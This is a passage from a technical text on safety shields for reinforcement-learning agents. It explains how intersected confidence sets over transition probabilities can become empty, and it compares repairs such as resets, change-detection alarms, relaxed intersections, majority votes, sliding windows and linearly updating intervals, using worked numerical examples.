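Small errors can go undetected for a very long time. If the stored upper bound is 0.098 and the true crash probability is 0.102, the Hoeffding radius has to fall to about 0.004 before new estimates conflict with the bound, which takes about 115,000 visits. The harm per visit is slight because the risk is only 0.002 above the tolerance.

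The intersection can be very narrow even when its error is large. In the example where the risk rises to 0.15 after 800 visits, the intersection is [0.069, 0.088] after another 1,000 visits. After another 1,700 it is [0.0876, 0.0880], more than a hundred times narrower than the raw interval at that update. Anyone who takes this width as a measure of uncertainty will think the crash probability is known almost exactly, just before the set becomes empty. Howard and colleagues warn of misleading conclusions at this point and consider the sets without intersection more sensible when the quantity drifts.

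However, the narrowness can serve as a warning. With pooled data and a constant probability, old intervals rarely tighten the current one by much, so an intersection far narrower than the latest raw set is suspicious. The program can compare the two widths at every update with very little computation.

The comparison needs fresh data, and an overly strict shield lets the agent collect very little. An action with a false lower bound above the tolerance stays forbidden, and if random steps try it once in every 80 passes through the state, collecting 1,720 visits takes about 138,000 passes. When the shield wrongly permits an action, the agent collects the data that expose the error by taking that action, but it crashes in the process.

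## When the intersection becomes empty

A wrong bound can stay in the running intersection for thousands of visits. When new data contradict it, no transition probabilities fit all the raw sets, so the check that the intersection is non-empty fails. The failure shows that something is wrong but leaves the program with no confidence set from which to compute a shield.

### What emptiness proves

If one fixed set of transition probabilities, T, produced all the data and every raw set contains T, then the intersection contains T too. An empty intersection therefore proves that at least one raw set excludes T or that no single T produced the data. If the sets have simultaneous coverage and their assumptions hold, the chance of ever reaching an empty intersection is below the error probability δ, as Wang and Ramdas note.

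An empty intersection doesn't show which set is wrong. Suppose one update puts a crash probability between 0.02 and 0.08, and a later one puts it between 0.09 and 0.15. If the true value is 0.05, the later interval is wrong; if it is 0.12, the earlier one is wrong; and if it is 0.085, both are. With several successors, the intersection can be empty even when every two sets overlap, as in the earlier example of three batches. Storing each bound with the number of the update that produced it helps an engineer check what happened at that time.

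The size of δ gives some indication of the cause. If the program splits δ = 0.05 over 1,000 transitions, bad luck empties any given transition's interval with probability at most 0.00005. If the designer puts the chance that this transition's probability will drift enough to empty the interval at 1 per cent, such drift is at least 200 times as likely as bad luck. Howard and colleagues also consider drift the likely interpretation. However, a faulty sensor or a missing state variable would look much the same.

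### The shield at that moment

The worst-case safety value is a minimum over the confidence set. By convention, the minimum of an empty set is infinity, so a literal reading would permit the action at any threshold. Code that doesn't check for an empty set can also wrongly permit the action. Suppose the stored upper bound on the crash probability is 0.098, so the safe successor has a probability of at least 0.902, and the latest raw interval for the crash is [0.11, 0.15]. The lower bounds of the two successors now sum to 1.012. A routine that starts from the lower bounds and adds the remainder, −0.012, to the crash gets a crash probability of 0.098 and a safety value of 0.902. With θ = 0.10, it permits the action.

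The program could keep the last shield it computed from a non-empty set. This is harmless if the wrong bound made the shield too strict, but not if it made the shield too permissive. In the drift example, where the crash probability rises from 0.04 to 0.15 after 800 visits, the last shield still permits the action.

Resetting the whole model to return to the initial shield could remove the protection the reset was meant to restore. With no data, a strict threshold shield forbids every action that might cause a crash, but the fallback rule of Brorholt and colleagues permits all actions in a state where all their values are close to zero. If the cause of the empty set is local, it is better to reset only the state-action pair affected. Even then, in the earlier example of the narrow bridge, discarding the bound on the bridge's crash probability would withdraw the action leading to the bridge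 in all ten neighbouring states.

A third option is to hand control to a backup policy, such as braking or landing. The backup's safety must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. For example, a backup that relies on braking is little help if the bounds conflict because a brake has worn out.

Until someone finds the cause, the program can also use the union of the conflicting sets. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* that a union contains the true value at least as reliably as any of its members, but is usually too large. In the drift example, the stored upper bound is 0.088 and the raw interval at the contradiction is about [0.088, 0.142]. The union's upper end is 0.142, so the shield withdraws the action. The union still excludes the new crash probability of 0.15, because the raw interval pools visits from before and after the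 change.

### Dropping the intersection

Howard and colleagues recommend using the sets without intersecting them when the estimated quantity drifts. Once the intersection became empty, the program would use only the latest raw set, so any update could withdraw permitted actions.

A pooled raw set averages over old and new data, so it can be a poor estimate of the present risk. In the earlier case with 10,000 visits before the change, a program that only drops the intersection keeps permitting the action for another 5,300 visits after the contradiction, and the agent crashes about 800 times during those visits. The program should therefore forbid the action when it detects the contradiction, without waiting for the raw bound to rise.

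Wang and Ramdas describe a way to continue intersecting when the mean drifts. They use a set of possible histories (μ₁, …, μₜ), with a separate mean for each observation, instead of a set of values for one constant mean. Later data can rule out histories, and the intersection of these sets keeps its coverage. But each new observation adds a mean that the earlier sets don't restrict, so yesterday's low bound on the crash probability doesn't apply to today's. An action permitted yesterday may therefore no longer be permitted today, even though the sets of histories are nested. Wang and Ramdas also leave the exact shape of these sets to future work.

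### Resetting the sequence

Resetting discards the old data and starts a new confidence sequence. The idea comes from A/B testing, where a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and compares the results. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) developed statistics for a commercial platform whose customers watch their tests continuously and stop them whenever they like. According to Howard and colleagues, Johari's group later intersected the intervals and reset the experiment if the intersection became empty, on the grounds that the old data were no longer relevant.

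Howard and colleagues object that an estimate can go from very high precision to "knowing almost nothing" in a single step. In the drift example, the interval is less than 0.001 wide just before the contradiction and [0, 1] just after. An experimenter testing a web page can wait for more visitors, but a shield has to forbid the action, so new data come only from random steps. If the alarm was false and the crash probability is still 0.04, the Beta test needs about 275 new visits. At one visit in every 80 passes through the state, that takes about 22,000 passes.

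The new sequence is valid even though the old data determined when it starts, because later outcomes don't depend on that decision. Its coverage guarantee holds only if the probability stays constant after the reset. Each new sequence also adds its own chance of error. The program can keep the total below δ, however many resets occur, by giving each sequence a smaller share than the last, as it can for updates. The set of permitted actions never shrinks between resets, but it may shrink at a reset.

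A full reset also discards the visits made since the change, which are the most useful. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) constructs a confidence set for the time of the change, consisting of all times before the alarm that a statistical test fails to reject. A program could keep only the data after the latest of these times. If the set covered visits 750 to 900 and the alarm came at visit 2,520, the program would keep 1,620 visits. However, one version of the method assumes that the distribution before the change is known, whereas a shield has only an estimate. An ordinary interval for the kept visits also wouldn't be valid, because the data determined where they begin.

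### Change alarms

Shekhar and Ramdas's detector starts a new confidence sequence at every observation. It can react sooner than a single running intersection because one of its sequences starts right after the change and uses no data from before it. Their earlier detector instead compares a forward sequence with sequences that run backwards from the latest observation. The newer detector roughly doubles the guaranteed average time to a false alarm and also works for many kinds of dependent data.

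Even a small error probability α for each sequence adds up over a long training run. If every visit starts a new sequence and α = 0.0001, then up to 100 of the sequences started in a million visits may be wrong on average, and each could cause a false withdrawal. The program can instead start a sequence only at every fiftieth visit, which reduces false alarms and computation but delays detection by at most about 50 visits.

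The guarantee on the delay is less useful for a shield. For changes in a mean, Shekhar and Ramdas require at least

64 · ln(64/(Δ²α)) / Δ²

observations before a change of size Δ. For a rise from 0.04 to 0.15 with α = 0.0001, that is about 94,000 visits. The detector may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

They also treat the case where the designer knows which values are possible before the change. This suits a shield better, because a shield only has to detect whether the crash probability now exceeds the tolerance, not whether it has changed. If the designer specifies the range from 0 to 0.10, the alarm sounds when some sequence excludes every value in that range. The delay guarantee then holds regardless of how much data came before the change.

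With the Beta test and α = 0.0001, a rise to 0.15 triggers this alarm after about 1,050 visits and 157 crashes, assuming expected counts. The raw shield in the drift example withdrew the action after 130 visits. It reacts sooner because it withdraws an action once the data no longer show that it is safe, while the alarm requires evidence that it is too risky. But after 10,000 earlier visits, the raw shield needs 8,320 more visits, while the alarm still needs about 1,050.

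A variant limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α by giving the sequence that starts at visit n a share of 6α/(π²n²), but its delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. With a total α of 0.05, the delay is about 1,700 visits if the change comes after 800 visits, and about 2,100 if it comes after 10,000.

After an alarm, the program still has to reset the affected sequence or hand over to a backup, because the alarm doesn't repair the confidence set. Permissions therefore grow only between alarms.

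### Tolerating a few wrong sets

A program can make an empty intersection less likely by allowing for some wrong sets from the start. In set-membership control, Luc Jaulin's q-relaxed intersection contains every value that belongs to all but at most q of the sets. *Contractor Filters* (2026) applies it to a sliding window of ℓ measurements and proves that the result contains the system's true state as long as at most q measurements in the window are outliers.

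For a shield, this means keeping the (q + 1)th smallest upper bound and the (q + 1)th largest lower bound for each successor. In the earlier three-batch example, the ordinary intersection was empty, but q = 1 gives each successor the interval [0.28, 0.52]. The resulting box always contains the exact relaxed intersection and may be larger.

If q is fixed and the program keeps all its sets, permissions still only grow. The relaxed intersection drops a model once more than q sets exclude it, and the number of sets excluding a model never falls. The intersection is therefore nested, and it tolerates up to q wrong sets. It can still become empty if more than q are wrong, and raising q at that point restores discarded models.

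The tolerance also allows narrower raw intervals. If each of K sets has error probability α, the chance that more than q of them are wrong is at most Kα/(q + 1). With K = 100 and q = 4, each set can have an error probability of 0.0025 instead of 0.0005. For an estimated crash probability of 0.04 and θ = 0.10, this reduces the visits needed for one low enough Hoeffding bound from 1,152 to 929. But the shield needs five such bounds before it permits the action. With an update every 80 visits, this takes 1,280 visits, compared with 1,200 for the ordinary intersection.

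Pooled data cause a more serious problem, because successive sets share most of their visits and one unlucky batch can make many of them wrong. If the program updates after every visit, setting q = 1 may delay the contradiction by only a visit or two. The method suits separate batches better, since one unlucky batch then affects only one set.

Gasparin and Ramdas study a majority vote, which keeps every value that belongs to more than half of the K sets. Its coverage is at least 1 − 2α for any K, whereas an ordinary intersection guarantees only 1 − Kα. On average, at most a fraction α of the sets are wrong, so by Markov's inequality the chance that at least half of them are wrong is at most 2α. The vote is far more reliable when the sets are independent; for eleven separate batches and α = 0.05, their formula limits the chance of error to about 1.2 per cent.

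A majority vote can withdraw permissions even when the environment hasn't changed. Suppose three successive updates give upper bounds of 0.098, 0.101 and 0.102. After two updates, a majority requires both sets, so the combined bound is 0.098 and a shield with θ = 0.10 permits the action. After three, any two sets form a majority, so the bound rises to 0.101 and the shield withdraws the action. In addition, the 1 − 2α guarantee covers only a single fixed update, not the whole series of shields.

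The vote also does not necessarily save data. The program can get 95 per cent coverage by using α = 0.025 for each set, and the Hoeffding bound for the example then falls to 0.10 after 609 visits. However, if the program updates after every visit, the 608 earlier sets still allow higher values, so the vote permits the action only after 1,216 visits.

The merged set can also be empty, with probability at most 2α, or it can consist of several intervals with gaps between them. In the second case, a shield can use a single interval that covers them all, as Gasparin and Ramdas suggest.

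Another repair widens the error bounds just enough to make the sets overlap. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) does this when distance measurements contradict each other, and requires the resulting set to contain a ball of a chosen radius. In a shield, a minimal enlargement could be dangerous, because it gives no reason to think that the sets contain the true crash probability. If the stored upper bound is 0.088 and the new lower bound is 0.090, widening each by 0.001 leaves the single value 0.089. A shield with θ = 0.10 would then permit the action, even if the crash probability had risen to 0.15.

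### Sliding windows

A program can limit how long a mistake lasts by intersecting only a window of the most recent raw sets. An old error disappears when its set leaves the window, but a correct tight bound can be lost the same way, and the shield may then withdraw a permitted action. If each raw set is computed from all data since the start, the newest set still depends on old visits, so the program has to apply the window to the data as well.

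The length of the data window limits how precise the shield can be. With the Hoeffding intervals of the crash example, a shield with a window shorter than 513 visits would never permit the action when the estimated crash probability is 0.04.

If the crash probability rises from 0.04 to 0.15, a shield that uses a raw interval based on the last 800 visits withdraws the action after about 90 visits and 13 crashes, however long the agent had been acting before. But even if the probability stays at 0.04, the interval's upper bound exceeds 0.10 about 4 per cent of the time, which makes the shield withdraw the action wrongly. With a window of 1,600 visits, such false withdrawals almost never happen, but the shield takes about 380 visits and 57 crashes to react to the rise.

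The window should count visits to the action rather than elapsed time. If data expire after a fixed time, a forbidden action eventually has no data left and becomes indistinguishable from an untried one. An action that the agent hasn't used for a while can lose its permission in the same way. Counting visits avoids both problems, but a forbidden action then keeps its old data until random steps supply new data.

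### A transition that the model had ruled out

With an assumed minimum transition probability of p_min = 0.01, the program may declare an action's list of successors complete after 368 visits, as in the earlier example. If the agent then crashes at visit 5,000, the crash has probability zero under every model in the set, so this one observation rules out all of them.

The usual check may miss this contradiction, depending on which confidence bound it uses. After one crash in 5,000 visits, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the crash probability is about 0.000005, which is above the stored upper bound of zero, so the check detects the contradiction. Hoeffding's lower bound stays at zero until the agent has crashed nearly 100 times in 5,000 visits, so the check would miss a single crash. The program should compare every observed transition directly with the list of possible successors instead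 of relying on the intervals.

One crash in 5,000 visits suggests a probability near 0.0002, so p_min was probably too high. The program used the same p_min for every other action, so their successor lists may also be incomplete, and it has to give the missing successors non-zero upper bounds again. For an action with 400 visits and no crash, the upper bound on the crash probability changes from zero to the Clopper–Pearson value of about 0.009.

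These small bounds can make the shield withdraw many permissions. For the action that crashed once, the new upper bound is 0.0011. If the agent has to take that risk on each of 100 steps, its total risk could be 10.5 per cent, which exceeds θ = 0.10.

### Linearly updating intervals

The linearly updating intervals of Suilen and colleagues avoid emptiness by not intersecting anything. Each successor i has current bounds Lᵢ and Uᵢ, and the program assumes that they represent between n₁ and n₂ earlier visits. After N new visits, of which kᵢ led to successor i, the new bounds are

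(n · Lᵢ + kᵢ) / (n + N) and (n · Uᵢ + kᵢ) / (n + N).

For the lower bounds, n is the larger number n₂ if every observed frequency kⱼ/N is at least Lⱼ, and the smaller number n₁ if any frequency is lower. For the upper bounds, n is n₂ if every frequency is at most Uⱼ, and n₁ if any is higher. A conflict in one successor therefore reduces the weight of the old bounds for all successors. The program then adds N to both n₁ and n₂.

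The next table shows an update with n₁ = 200 and n₂ = 300. Only the crash frequency conflicts with its old interval. It is too high, so the upper bounds use 200 and the lower bounds use 300.

| Successor | Old interval | Outcomes in 100 visits | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | [0.72, 0.82] | 75 | [0.728, 0.797] |
| Exposed | [0.14, 0.26] | 15 | [0.143, 0.223] |
| Crash | [0.02, 0.03] | 10 | [0.040, 0.053] |

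The crash interval moves up, and its width grows from 0.010 to 0.013. If crashes are the only danger, a shield with θ = 0.05 permits the action before the update and withdraws it afterwards. The intersection of the old and new crash intervals would be empty.

With two successors and the default starting intervals, a conflict moves the interval but never widens it. One frequency is too high exactly when the other is too low, so both bounds use the same n and the width shrinks to n/(n + N) of its previous value.

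The new intervals always admit a distribution, because the new lower bounds sum to (n · ΣLᵢ + N)/(n + N), which is at most 1 if the old ones summed to at most 1, and by the same reasoning, the new upper bounds sum to at least 1. A program that uses this rule therefore never gets the warning that an empty intersection provides.

The missing finite-sample guarantee matters more as data accumulate. By default, each interval starts at almost [0, 1] and represents 5 to 10 earlier visits. If the program processes 800 visits with 32 crashes in one update, the interval becomes about [32/810, 42/810], or [0.040, 0.052]. The lower bound in effect adds ten imaginary safe visits to the data, and the upper bound adds ten imaginary crashes. The interval's width shrinks like 1/N, but the typical error of an observed frequency shrinks only like 1/√N. With a true crash probability of 0.04, the upper bound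 is too low about 4 per cent of the time after 800 visits, 30 per cent after 8,000 and 43 per cent after 80,000. The errors are small, around 0.002 at 8,000 visits, so they mainly affect actions near the threshold.

The rapid narrowing helps an agent that seeks reward. In all six environments of their main comparison, Suilen and colleagues' method was the first to find an optimal policy. In their chain experiment with a sudden change, they capped n₁ and n₂ at 20 and 30, at 200 and 300, or not at all.

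One action advances the agent along the chain with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start, another has these probabilities reversed, and a third makes the two outcomes equally likely. So after the change, the agent has to switch to the opposite action. While exploring, the agent followed an optimistic policy with probability 0.8 and otherwise chose among the remaining actions. Point estimates and UCRL2 did not perform as well as the linearly updating intervals here, even with similar caps.

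A lower cap makes the bound adapt faster. Suppose a crash bound is 0.04 after 10,000 visits, and 150 crashes occur in the next 1,000 visits. Without a cap, the bound rises only to 0.050. With caps of 200 and 300 it rises to 0.132, and with caps of 20 and 30 it rises to 0.148, close to the new crash frequency of 0.15.

The cap also makes the intervals overconfident when nothing changes. With two successors, updates of 100 visits and caps of 200 and 300, each update reduces the width by at least a quarter. After twenty updates, the width is less than half a per cent of the original, while the centre still moves by about 0.01 with the latest data. The chain experiment measured how quickly an agent found a good policy, so it doesn't show that such intervals are safe for a shield. The agent could also try every action, whereas a shield would have restricted the data it collected.

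### Permissions after a repair

An action's worst-case value may meet the threshold only because the confidence set excludes a particular model. If a repair restores that model, whatever statistical method it uses, the value can fall below the threshold, and the shield then has to withdraw the action. Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, accept such withdrawals from the start. Their shield constantly adapts its model to observations of a changing environment, and they demonstrate it on urban traffic control.

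| Repair | Rule | Guarantee | Can it withdraw permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the intersection | Use the latest raw set | With a suitable confidence sequence, covers the average probability so far | Yes, at any update |
| Reset | Discard old data and start a new sequence | Covers the new probability if it stays constant | Yes, at each reset |
| Change alarm, then reset | Start a sequence at every visit and reset when they conflict | Average time to a false alarm of at least 1/α visits | Yes, at each alarm |
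| Relaxed intersection | Keep models that at most q sets exclude | Contains the truth if at most q sets are wrong | Only if q rises or old sets expire |
| Majority vote | Keep models that lie in more than half the sets | Coverage of at least 1 − 2α at one fixed update | Yes, at any update |
| Sliding window | Forget old sets and data | Contains the truth if every set in the window does | Yes, when a tight bound expires |
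| Smallest enlargement | Widen the bounds until the sets overlap | Consistency only | Yes, at each enlargement |
| Linearly updating intervals | Give old bounds less weight when data conflict | None for finite data | Yes, at any update |

The program also has to discard everything it derived from the abandoned sets. A shield with a risk budget may have stored the smallest risk bound β found so far for each state, and those bounds stop being valid when the set grows. A rule against revoking permissions would keep an action permitted after the repair, even if the permission was based on the abandoned sets. When computing a multi-strategy, the constraint that preserves earlier permissions may leave the optimisation problem without a solution.

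The program should compute the new shield between episodes if possible, because withdrawing an action during a run can strand the agent. If a contradiction arises during a run, the program needs a backup that works from the agent's current state, not just from the initial one.
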